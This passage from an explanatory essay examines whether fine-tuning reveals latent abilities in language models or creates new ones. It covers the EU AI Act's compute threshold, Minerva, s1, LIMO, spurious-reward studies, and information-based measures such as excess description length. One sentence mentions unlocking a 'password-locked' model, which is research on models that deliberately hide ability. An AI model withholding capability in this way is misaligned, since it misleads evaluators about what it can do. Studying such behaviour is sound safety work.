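The Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly and to involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. It also thinks the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee how such a modification would change any systemic risk. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, and the Commission wants to treat models of all sizes equally. It acknowledged that few modifications might reach the threshold at the time and called the rule primarily forward-looking.

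This rule concerns how much a model has changed and doesn't distinguish revealing an ability from creating one. Minerva's training produced a large gain on MATH but used roughly a tenth of PaLM's compute, so it would have fallen well short of the threshold even if an outside company had done it. The threshold wouldn't have applied to Google, because it trained both models. According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), further training by the original provider never produces a new model under the guidelines.

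*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes the weaknesses of compute thresholds in general. They miss small fine-tunes that remove a model's safeguards, the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and a developer can stop just below it. One alternative is to test the model before and after the extra training. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe comparing the two versions' capabilities or their answers to individual questions in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research service. They treat compute and data as possible proxies for these differences.

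The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it lists fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover among its options. The one-third figure isn't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Is post-training still light?

Post-training usually means everything developers do to a model after pretraining. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described the labs' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that increases in that spending were producing major gains in capability and that the labs were intent on raising it further.

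Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed that it spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). That is a compute fraction above 100%. Digital Applied concludes that post-training compute now exceeds pretraining compute at the frontier labs generally, but one company's disclosure is weak evidence for that. The leading labs don't appear to have published their current shares, so outsiders can't tell whether the typical figure is 20% or 200%.

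It is clear enough, though, that frontier post-training is using more compute. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, told an audience in November that the resources needed for complete, frontier-level post-training were rapidly putting it out of many researchers' reach, as had happened with pretraining by early 2023. The word "light" still fits a fine-tune on a thousand examples, but it poorly describes what the leading developers now do between pretraining and release.

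The same growth may make the EU's one-third threshold matter more. A company that did reinforcement learning on another company's model at the scale Cursor reported would probably pass it. The comparison isn't exact, because the EU's denominator is the original model's training compute, which may include post-training by the original developer.

A large training run on top of earlier post-training is also hard to interpret. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning for programming. The additional training raised its score from 44.2% to 50.0% on one programming test and from 68.5% to 73.0% on another. Cognition gives no compute fraction for this training, but even an exact one wouldn't show whether SWE-2 can solve problems that Kimi K3 never could or solves the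 same ones more often.

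## Whether the training data was new: the case of mathematics

The compute fraction doesn't measure data novelty, which is the extent to which the fine-tuning data contains facts or methods that were absent from the pretraining data. If a new ability depends on such facts or methods, then fine-tuning created it. If the data contained nothing new, the model probably had the ability already, though practice can also build skill. A chess player can improve for years by playing against themselves without reading anything new about chess, and reinforcement learning might improve a model in the same way.

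### New facts, new methods and new formats

Fine-tuning data can contain new facts, such as the population of a town that wasn't mentioned in the model's earlier training data, or new methods, such as completing the square, which apply to many problems. It can also present familiar material in a new format, such as putting the final answer in a box. The definition of data novelty excludes formats because a model that learns to box its answers hasn't learned any mathematics.

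It's often hard to tell whether a fact is new to a model. Outsiders usually can't search the pretraining data, and a model may have read a fact without retaining it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, therefore judged novelty by what the model could answer. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each factual question with 10 different prompts, and collected its top answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. If none of the 170 answers was correct, they counted the fact as unknown. About 36% of the facts were unknown by this test, although some may well have been in the pretraining text.

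They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts, and it learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, it got worse at recalling facts it had known before fine-tuning.

The result that best separates learning facts from learning formats comes from a model trained only on unknown facts. When training stopped early, the model answered 95.6% of the test questions whose answers the base model had known best. It had apparently learned how to respond from examples whose facts it mostly hadn't learned yet. After 50 passes through the training data, it had memorised all the new facts, but its score on the same questions had fallen to 55.8%. One possible reason is that models that have learned new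 facts become more likely to produce the new answers even in irrelevant contexts, as *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports.

A change of format can look like a large gain in ability. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using multiple-choice tests of other subjects. On 500 science questions, one model's score rose by 30.6 percentage points when the marking program read only answers inside a box, but by 9.8 points when the program also read answers in the surrounding text of the same outputs. Across four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each, 82% of the apparent gain on such tests came from format.

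The size of the format gain varies, so format may not explain most gains from reinforcement learning. Lyu found almost no format gain for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe. On two mathematics tests, the effect was also close to zero for marking programs that read only the box, because the models already boxed nearly all their answers before training.

New methods are harder to study, since nobody has a list of the methods a model knows. Hendrycks and colleagues offer some early evidence. Along with MATH, they released over 100,000 exercises from the teaching website Khan Academy and about 5 million problems generated by 100 scripts, each covering a different mathematical concept. A model with 0.1 billion parameters trained on this material scored 5.4% on MATH. A fine-tuned model 130 times larger, which hadn't trained on it, scored 5.6%. Suitable data apparently made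 up for the difference in size, but both scores are so low that they are weak evidence about competition mathematics.

### What was new in Minerva's data

Lewkowycz and colleagues collected 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical text for Minerva, 17.5 billion from web pages and 21 billion from papers on the preprint server arXiv. They list both sources as absent from PaLM's pretraining data. The new text made up 95% of the training mixture, and the rest was general text of the kind PaLM had already seen.

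This looks like creation by the data novelty criterion, but new documents don't necessarily contain new facts or methods. Many textbooks and forums explain how to solve high-school competition problems, and PaLM's 780 billion pretraining tokens almost certainly included many of these explanations. Lewkowycz and colleagues don't measure how much of the mathematics in the new documents was missing from PaLM's original pretraining data.

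The new text did preserve mathematical notation. Much of it was in LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to type formulas, and MATH problems are in LaTeX too. Practice with notation is somewhere between learning a format and learning a method. It adds no theorems, but a model that loses track of a formula halfway through a problem will get the problem wrong even if it has read the theorems it needs.

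A simpler worry is that the new text contained the test problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the mathematical web pages for 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter Minerva had solved with high agreement between its samples. They inspected the 250 closest passages by hand and found none of the problems. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems the model had solved, and it did not do clearly better on the originals. These checks make memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of the gain, though the search didn't cover PaLM's original pretraining text.

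### Three sizes of model

Lewkowycz and colleagues trained three sizes of PaLM on this mixture. The table gives each model's score on MATH with one answer per problem. The odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction.

| Model size | Extra tokens | Compute fraction | MATH before | MATH after | Gain in points | Score multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
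| 8 billion | 164 billion | 21% | 1.5% | 14.1% | 12.6 | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| 62 billion | 109 billion | 14% | 4.4% | 27.6% | 23.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| 540 billion | 26 billion | 3% | 8.8% | 33.6% | 24.8 | 3.8 | 5.2 |

Minerva's compute fraction varies with model size, so no single figure fits all the models. A rough figure of a tenth, for example, is about three times too high for the largest model. That model saw only about two thirds of the new text, once, while the smallest went through the new text about four times.

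The smallest compute fraction brought the largest gain in points, but the order reverses when gains are measured as ratios or odds. Neither measure is the correct one, because a gain by a model that starts near zero looks small in points and large as a ratio. The table therefore doesn't settle whether the biggest model needed only a little extra training. The three models also differ in size, so the table can't show what would have happened if the largest had trained on 164 billion tokens.

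In a more informative experiment, Lewkowycz and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, on MATH's 7,500 training problems, each with a worked solution. The model therefore practiced on the same kinds of questions, notation and answers as the test. Its score rose from 1.5% to 5.6% at best, even though they chose the stopping point by looking at the test score. The same PaLM reached 14.1% after training on the broad mathematical text, and further fine-tuning on the MATH problems didn't improve that score.

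So learning what the test looks like accounted for at most about a third of the small model's gain. The rest required something that 7,500 worked solutions didn't provide, which could be new methods or just much more practice. This is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning created a capability in a model of that size. Lewkowycz and colleagues didn't report the same comparison for the 540-billion-parameter model, which started with more ability and might have gained more from the worked solutions.

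### The same training on other tests

Minerva's training had very different effects on different tests. These are the scores of the 540-billion-parameter model with one answer per problem:

| Test | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 8.8% | 33.6% | 5.2 |
| Undergraduate problems from MIT courses | 7.1% | 17.6% | 2.8 |
| Science and mathematics questions from MMLU | 58.7% | 63.9% | 1.2 |
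| GSM8K | 56.5% | 58.8% | 1.1 |

GSM8K consists of school word problems in ordinary English, which mostly need a few steps of arithmetic. The 26 billion tokens of extra training raised the largest model's score on it by only about 2 points. There was plenty of room to improve, since majority voting over 40 answers raised PaLM's score by about 18 points, to 74.4%, without any extra training.

One explanation is that PaLM already had most of the ability GSM8K requires, so the new data added little. MATH contains many more formulas than GSM8K, which may matter too. Either way, whether Minerva's training created mathematical ability depends on the kind of mathematics.

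Whether the training data was new also depends on the model. The same training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 4.1% to 16.2% and the 62-billion-parameter model's from 33.0% to 52.4%, but the largest model learned almost nothing about word problems from it. Data can be new to one model and familiar to another even when both were pretrained on the same corpus, because the larger model learned more from that corpus. Whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or created it therefore has to be judged for a specific model and task.

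### Did Minerva pass a human?

Minerva passed only the lowest human baseline on MATH, and only by voting among 64 attempts at each problem. That baseline, 40%, is one student's score on 20 problems, with one attempt at each and an average of three minutes per problem. The six students in the sample got 86 of their 120 answers right, or 72%, and five of them individually scored higher than Minerva did even with voting.

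Voting also makes the comparison with PaLM unfair. The usual before-and-after figures are 8.8% and 50.3%, but the first is for a single answer, while the second uses majority voting. Lewkowycz and colleagues don't report PaLM's score on MATH with majority voting, so their results don't show how much of the 41.5-point difference came from training.

Majority voting about doubled Minerva's odds of a correct answer on MATH at all three sizes, and it slightly more than doubled PaLM's odds on GSM8K. If it also doubled PaLM's odds on MATH, PaLM's score would have risen from 8.8% to roughly 16%. Voting might help less when a model is so often wrong, since the most common answer may then be a common mistake. PaLM with voting would probably still have scored far below Minerva, and most of the difference between 8.8% and 50.3% would still be due to training. Testing PaLM with voting on MATH would have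 taken little compute compared with training Minerva, and it would have replaced this estimate with a measurement.

Poland's national mathematics exam provides a much larger human sample, about 270,000 students a year. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 57%, which Lewkowycz and colleagues say was the national average in 2021, and the largest Minerva scored 65%. An example question in their paper comes from the May 2022 exam, so the scores and the average may be from different years, and one year's exam can be harder than another's. If the models took the 2022 exam, its questions can't have been in the training data, because the web pages in that data date from January 2022 or earlier.

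The Polish result is better evidence that Minerva was within the ordinary human range at school mathematics than the student's score is. But it doesn't help decide whether fine-tuning elicited that ability or created it, because Lewkowycz and colleagues don't report a PaLM score on the exam.

### A thousand worked solutions

By 2025, researchers were getting large gains in mathematics from far less data. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, on 1,000 difficult questions, each with a long solution written by a Google reasoning model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem competition for strong high-school students. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems to 15. It reached 56.7% when software stopped it from finishing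 too early and added the word "Wait" to keep it working.

Unlike the Minerva experiment, this one included the voting control. Even with majority voting over 64 answers per problem, the original model never matched the fine-tuned one. The gain therefore came from more than selecting the original model's most frequent answer.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same starting model on 817 worked solutions in *LIMO*. They report that its AIME score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%, and its score on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, from 79.4% to 94.8%. The starting model's AIME score is 10 points lower than in the s1 experiment. This may be partly because Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 randomly sampled answers per problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues took the single most likely answer. The measured gain depends on scoring choices like this as well as on the training.

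Both teams think the ability was already in the model. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning merely activated it, and compare this to the superficial alignment hypothesis, an earlier claim that fine-tuning teaches a model little. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that success with 1,000 examples reveals a latent reasoning capability.

There is good evidence for at least part of this. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the s1 solutions correct, so the model can't have learned mainly from their answers. Training on all 59,000 solutions in the original pool gave about the same results as training on the chosen 1,000. Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on their 817 solutions. This older model has the same architecture and size but weaker pretraining in mathematics, and it reached only 10.0% on AIME. Since the fine-tuning data was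 identical, most of the 47-point difference must have come from what the two models had learned earlier.

But the older model's failure only shows that the solutions weren't enough on their own. Like the Portuguese speaker who picks up Spanish within weeks, the newer model may have been well prepared for the ability without yet having it. The worked solutions may have supplied a method that the model lacked or rarely used: working at length, checking each step and going back after a mistake. A model can learn such a method from a small number of examples, even if some are wrong, because the method applies to every problem.

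Some of Ye and colleagues' other results fit this reading. Fine-tuning on 100,000 conventional worked solutions lowered the model's average score across ten tests from 49.9% to 32.3%, while fine-tuning on their own 817 solutions raised it to 72.8%. In a separate comparison on 500 problems, training on the best-organised solutions, with steps explained and checked, gave AIME scores about 15 points higher than training on the poorest. The way the solutions were written mattered more than how much mathematics they contained. My best guess is that the mathematical knowledge was latent, but I would leave open whether the habit of using it at length was latent or new.

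### Rewards from coin flips

The most extreme test of data novelty is to train with a signal that contains no mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. Rewarding answers at random raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, rewarding a particular wrong answer to each problem raised it by 24.1, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1.

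Random rewards can't teach a model algebra, so this result looks like very strong evidence of elicitation, but it didn't carry over well to other models or tests. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and that the gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a part of the training method that limits how far each token's probability can move in one update. If the limit is a fifth in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise to 0.12 or fall to 0.08. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to 0.72 but cannot reach its upper limit of 1.08, so clipping restricts only its decreases. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. The conference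 version of *Spurious Rewards* describes this as amplifying behaviours learned in pretraining. For this model, one such behaviour was reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to work well.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, think the Qwen model had seen the MATH-500 test during training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a test released after the Qwen model, its rate was zero. They also generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and on these only correct rewards brought steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that training with spurious rewards shifts Qwen models towards retrieving stored answers. If so, the training did reveal something latent, but it was closer to recall of memorized answers than to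 mathematical ability.

This also casts some doubt on the MATH-500 scores of s1 and LIMO, which started from a larger model in the same family. Contamination is less likely to explain all of LIMO's gains, because its score rose from 27.3% to 75.4% on a 2024 Chinese competition chosen to reduce this risk.

A low starting score makes gains look bigger too. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format substantially lowered the untrained Qwen model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several papers on reinforcement learning. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few solved examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

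*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both the clipping and the contamination explanations. It reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the strength of the starting model. A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

The most informative new evidence comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They tested saved versions of OLMo-2, a model whose developers publish snapshots from throughout its training, on newly generated arithmetic word problems. They trained each version with correct rewards and, separately, with random ones. These are the average results for three versions:

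| Point in OLMo-2's training | Score before | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with random rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 34 billion tokens | Low | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of main pretraining, 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| After 5 billion more tokens of selected, higher-quality text | 13.5% | Large | 26.8 points |

The new problems rule out contamination as a complete explanation. The version from the end of main pretraining started at 2.5% and averaged 82% after 500 steps of training with correct rewards, so its low initial score was a poor guide to its potential. The 5 billion tokens that followed main pretraining amounted to only 0.13% of the earlier training. They may have done more to make existing knowledge easier to bring out than to add to it, and Minerva's mathematical text could have worked partly in the same way.

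But the effect of random rewards is erratic. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four did much worse. Across twelve versions from the later stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. With results this variable, Wu and colleagues could easily have found no reliable gain in one Qwen model even if the effect is real in others. *Checking the Checkers*, which also appeared in October 2026, considers the dispute unresolved because the experiments used different prompts, models and training settings.

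Mao and colleagues also proved that a random reward tells the model nothing about which answers are correct. If R is the reward, C is whether the answer is correct, X is the question and H is everything that happened earlier in training, then

I(R; C | H, X) = 0,

where I is the information, in bits, that one quantity carries about another. In one experiment, they even replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run got above 23%. The best run overstates the typical effect, and picking it out requires the correct answers, but the contrast suggests that the instruction helped the model to practise a way of responding that it already had. Mao and colleagues accept that the change may be shallow, and that the model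 may only have learned to produce its correct answers more reliably.

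## How much information the training added

Unlike random rewards, ordinary training data carries information about the correct answers, and researchers can try to measure how much of that information ends up in the weights. If a handful of bits is enough to bring out an ability, the model probably had it already, whereas training probably supplied a good part of an ability that takes many millions of bits.

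### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Before anyone had measured how much information fine-tuning adds, some researchers thought the amount was small. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, and got an assistant that followed instructions well. They explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means turning a base model into a helpful assistant. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) quotes the original claim that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learned almost entirely during pre-training". On this view, later training teaches the model which format to use with people.

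*Continually self-improving AI* applies the idea to reasoning and concludes that pretraining sets the upper limit on what a model can achieve. Successful training on 1,000 worked solutions isn't enough to support that conclusion. It may show that one ability was already latent, but it can't show that fine-tuning never adds a new one.

Critics point out that scores on many tasks keep rising long after the first thousand examples. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples per task. Scores in mathematics, coding and questions that combine several facts rose roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 4, a model would need 16 times as many examples to double its score.

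They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting improved mostly within the first 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the data grew. In another comparison, they trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, the test of school word problems. The LIMA copy scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the other copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o judged the LIMA copy's responses better 84.4% of the time. Early support for the hypothesis came largely from judgements of this kind, which can reward a helpful manner more than a correct answer.

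These results refute the claim that a few examples are always enough, but they don't show that the later examples taught the model anything new, since it might just have needed practice. More direct evidence comes from *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, which describes fine-tuning base models on their own predictions, with no outside correct answers. With about 2,000 examples, this produced 91–99% of the gain that correct labels gave. With about 30,000, correct labels had a larger advantage. Perhaps the first couple of thousand labels mostly show a model which task to do and the rest add information it lacked, in which case both sides of the argument are partly right.

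### Excess description length

To settle such questions, someone has to count the bits. Donoway and colleagues do it like this:

1. Give the model the first question and record the cost of the correct answer, or label. The cost is the same penalty that developers use in pretraining, so a label to which the model gave a probability of one eighth costs 3 bits.
2. Train the model on that example. Then do the same with the next one, always recording the cost before training.
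3. Add up the costs of all n labels.
4. Finish the training, with further passes through the data if they help, and measure the average cost of a label on new questions. This is the final test loss.
5. Subtract n times the final test loss from the sum.

The result is the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L,

where ℓᵢ is the cost of label i just before the model trains on it, and L is the final test loss.

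Donoway and colleagues illustrate EDL with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. To give Bob the same trained model as hers, she sends him the answers one at a time, each compressed with the current model, and both of them train on each answer as it arrives. An answer that already has a high probability under the model takes almost no bits to send. EDL is the part of her message that made the model better at new questions. The rest encodes details that even the finished model can't predict.

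Suppose two models each train on eight examples. Both start at 3.0 bits per label and finish with a test loss of 0.5 bits. The first already has the ability, and the second has to learn it.

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum | EDL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitation | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| Creation | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 15.6 | 11.6 |

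Eight labels at the final test loss cost 8 × 0.5 = 4 bits, and subtracting 4 from each sum gives the EDL.

EDL per example also moves in opposite directions for elicitation and creation. After four examples, the EDL for elicitation is 4.7 − 4 × 0.5 = 2.7 bits, or 0.68 per example. After eight, the total is still 2.7 bits, or 0.34 per example, because the last four examples added nothing. For creation, suppose the test loss after four examples is 2.2 bits. The EDL is then 11.0 − 4 × 2.2 = 2.2 bits, or 0.55 per example, and after eight examples it has risen to 1.45 bits per example. Donoway and colleagues take a steady fall to indicate elicitation and an early rise to indicate creation.

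The total can mislead early in training. After four examples, the model learning from scratch had absorbed fewer bits than the other model because it had hardly started to learn. Dividing EDL by the improvement in loss helps correct for this. By the end of training, the improvement is 2.5 bits per label for both models, which gives 1.1 for elicitation and 4.6 for creation. These figures are roughly the number of examples each model would have to predict at its starting loss to accumulate the same EDL.

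### Noise, rules and formats

Random labels are the simplest check on the measure. If someone gives each question one of four answers at random, every label takes about 2 bits to encode, in training and in the test, so EDL is about zero. The model may memorise all the training labels, but this doesn't help it predict new random ones. A long training run on such labels would therefore have a high compute fraction and an EDL of about zero. Donoway and colleagues found that EDL fell to near zero in real models when they shuffled the labels.

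A single yes-or-no label can teach a model a lot. Such a label carries at most one bit of information on average, but an unlikely one can carry more. Suppose a model considers eight rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a particular question. The model then gives "yes" a probability of 1/8. If the label is "yes", it provides 3 bits and leaves a single rule, which the model can apply to every later question. If the label is "no", it provides 0.19 bits and leaves seven rules.

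A single demonstration can unlock a password-locked model. The model already has a strong and a weak way of answering, so the demonstration may only need to pick between them. Similarly, ten bits of information can pick one rule out of about a thousand, but they can't specify a rule the model doesn't have unless that rule is very short.

Creation often requires many separate pieces. In Donoway and colleagues' toy model of this, a task has K concepts, training examples draw on them at random, and seeing a concept once saves Δ bits on every later question about it. With n examples, the expected EDL per example is approximately

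(KΔ/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts worth 5 bits each, this value is 0.44 bits per example after 20 examples, peaks at 1.49 after 179, and falls to 0.50 after 1,000. Early on, the model can't use most of what it has learned, because most test questions concern concepts it hasn't seen. Near the end, new examples mostly repeat old concepts. The number of bits per example therefore also falls when training creates a capability, if the dataset is large enough, and researchers who start measuring at 1,000 examples could mistake creation for elicitation.

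Learning a format can also make creation look like elicitation. Suppose each answer has to begin with a set phrase that takes 12 bits to encode the first time and none afterwards, and the model doesn't get better at the answers themselves. Total EDL stays at 12 bits, so EDL per example is 6 bits after two examples and 1.2 after ten. This per-example curve falls as it does in elicitation, though the model has learned only a phrase. If the model later starts to learn the answers, the curve can turn upwards. But in the appendix of the same paper, the model improves steadily at format and content from the first example, and EDL per example rises from the start. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the bits in the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

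Averaging over all questions gives rare skills little weight. A rule that saves 5 bits on 1% of questions improves the average by only 0.05 bits per question. This weighting is reasonable for measuring general improvement, but a safety tester may care most about that 1%.

A more serious difficulty is that EDL depends on how the developer trains the model. Take the elicitation example again, but with a lower learning rate, so that the labels take 3.0, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 bits to encode. The model starts with the same weights and ends with the same test loss, but its EDL is now 6.7 bits instead of 2.7. If the test loss at each point equals the number of bits needed for the next label, EDL per example also rises, from 0.6 after one example to 1.3 after four, so slow training has made a latent ability look like a new one. Donoway and colleagues accept this dependence and advise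 researchers to keep the training method the same when they compare models or tasks. That makes comparisons fairer, but a single EDL figure still means little on its own.

### Thresholds and pre-teaching

Donoway and colleagues preview results for Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They report that an adapter matches full fine-tuning until it has to absorb too many bits for its size. It starts to fall behind at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter when training elicits a latent ability, and at more than 1 bit when training creates a new one. At these rates, an adapter with 65,536 parameters would start to fall behind between about 650 and 6,500 bits for a latent ability, but only after more than 65,000 bits for a new one.

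The difference in the limit is odd, since a parameter might be expected to hold as many bits in either case. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Adapters that learn something new therefore seem to fall behind at around the point where they reach capacity. Adapters that elicit an existing capability fall behind long before that, so lack of capacity probably isn't the cause for them. Donoway and colleagues leave both the explanation and the exact values open.

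Their pre-teaching experiment is better evidence that EDL tracks what a model has already learned. They first trained a model on a related skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then on the target task. Pre-teaching lowered the information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the curve from the one for creation to the one for elicitation. The target task was the same with and without pre-teaching, so its difficulty can't explain the change.

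This also shows that whether training revealed or created an ability depends on which stages we measure. The training on the target task counts as elicitation by itself, but the two stages together created the ability. Modern post-training has many stages, so measuring only the last one could make almost any ability look latent.

*Bits That Count*, a companion paper, reports the full experiments, which cover arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When an ability was latent, a few bits in a single example often unlocked much of the model's best performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked, to a comparable level, took orders of magnitude more information.

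### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues ignore the training run and measure only its product. They define the complexity of a task T at score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }.

If the program can also use a model's weights θ, the complexity becomes C(T_δ | θ). For school word problems, C(T_δ) is presumably enormous, because the program would have to include everything needed to understand English. If the program can use a good language model, it might need only a few lines of instructions. The difference C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) is how much information the model contains about the task.

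A model is adaptable to a task within b bits if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b. This definition has the same form as that of a latent capability, except that b limits the length of a program instead of the training. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many complex tasks need only short programs once a pretrained model is available.

In the experiments, a program is a Python script plus its data, and standard software libraries don't count toward its size. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried three kinds of program. The first contains a prompt with a few solved examples. The second contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them whenever it runs. The third contains the trained weights of an adapter or of the whole model. They use the model to compress any text in the program, so text that the model predicts well takes up very little space.

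The three pretrained models they tested score between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help. These are some of the scores that they reach with it:

| Pretrained model | Length of program | GSM8K score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo3-32B | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6%, its best |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4%, its best |

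The first row is strong evidence of elicitation. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and the script for a prompt alone takes up 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program was one of these, its solved examples took only 654 bits. That is too few to encode English and arithmetic, so Olmo3-32B must already have had nearly everything it needed to solve most GSM8K problems. Gaining the next six points took a program about 275 times as long.

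The SmolLM3 figure is probably much too high, although it looks like equally strong evidence of creation. The weights of a 3-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, take up about 6 gigabytes, so the program apparently contains a whole fine-tuned model. Those weights came from training on a dataset that compresses to about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes. A program could instead contain the dataset and repeat the training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make this argument against earlier work that estimated the information in a fine-tune at one bit per parameter, but it also applies to their own figure.

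No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program for every task, so researchers can only report the shortest one they have found, which gives an upper bound. A small bound is informative, but a large one may only mean that nobody has found a shorter program. The complexity of a task without any model is even harder to estimate, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't give a figure for it.

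They also see no principled way to choose a cutoff for b and δ, so they report the whole curve of lengths and scores. The curve is a partial answer to Raghavendra and colleagues. A short program may take a model to 72% while the remaining points need far more information, so much of the ability could be latent even if scores keep improving with more data.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on post-trained versions of the two smaller models. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and lengthening programs beyond about 10,000 bits now barely helped. They interpret this as post-training bringing out what the model had learned in pretraining. However, they point out that both models' post-training data included training data for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test, so they added translation and a reasoning task to help separate the effects. Shorter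 programs can't show whether post-training revealed an ability or created it, because if post-training creates an ability, the necessary information moves into the weights and the program no longer has to supply it.

Program length also doesn't measure the work of finding the program, which can be enormous even when the program is short, just as a short random password can be very hard to guess. For someone worried about misuse, a short program that takes years to find is very different from one that anybody could write in an afternoon.

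### A handful of parameters

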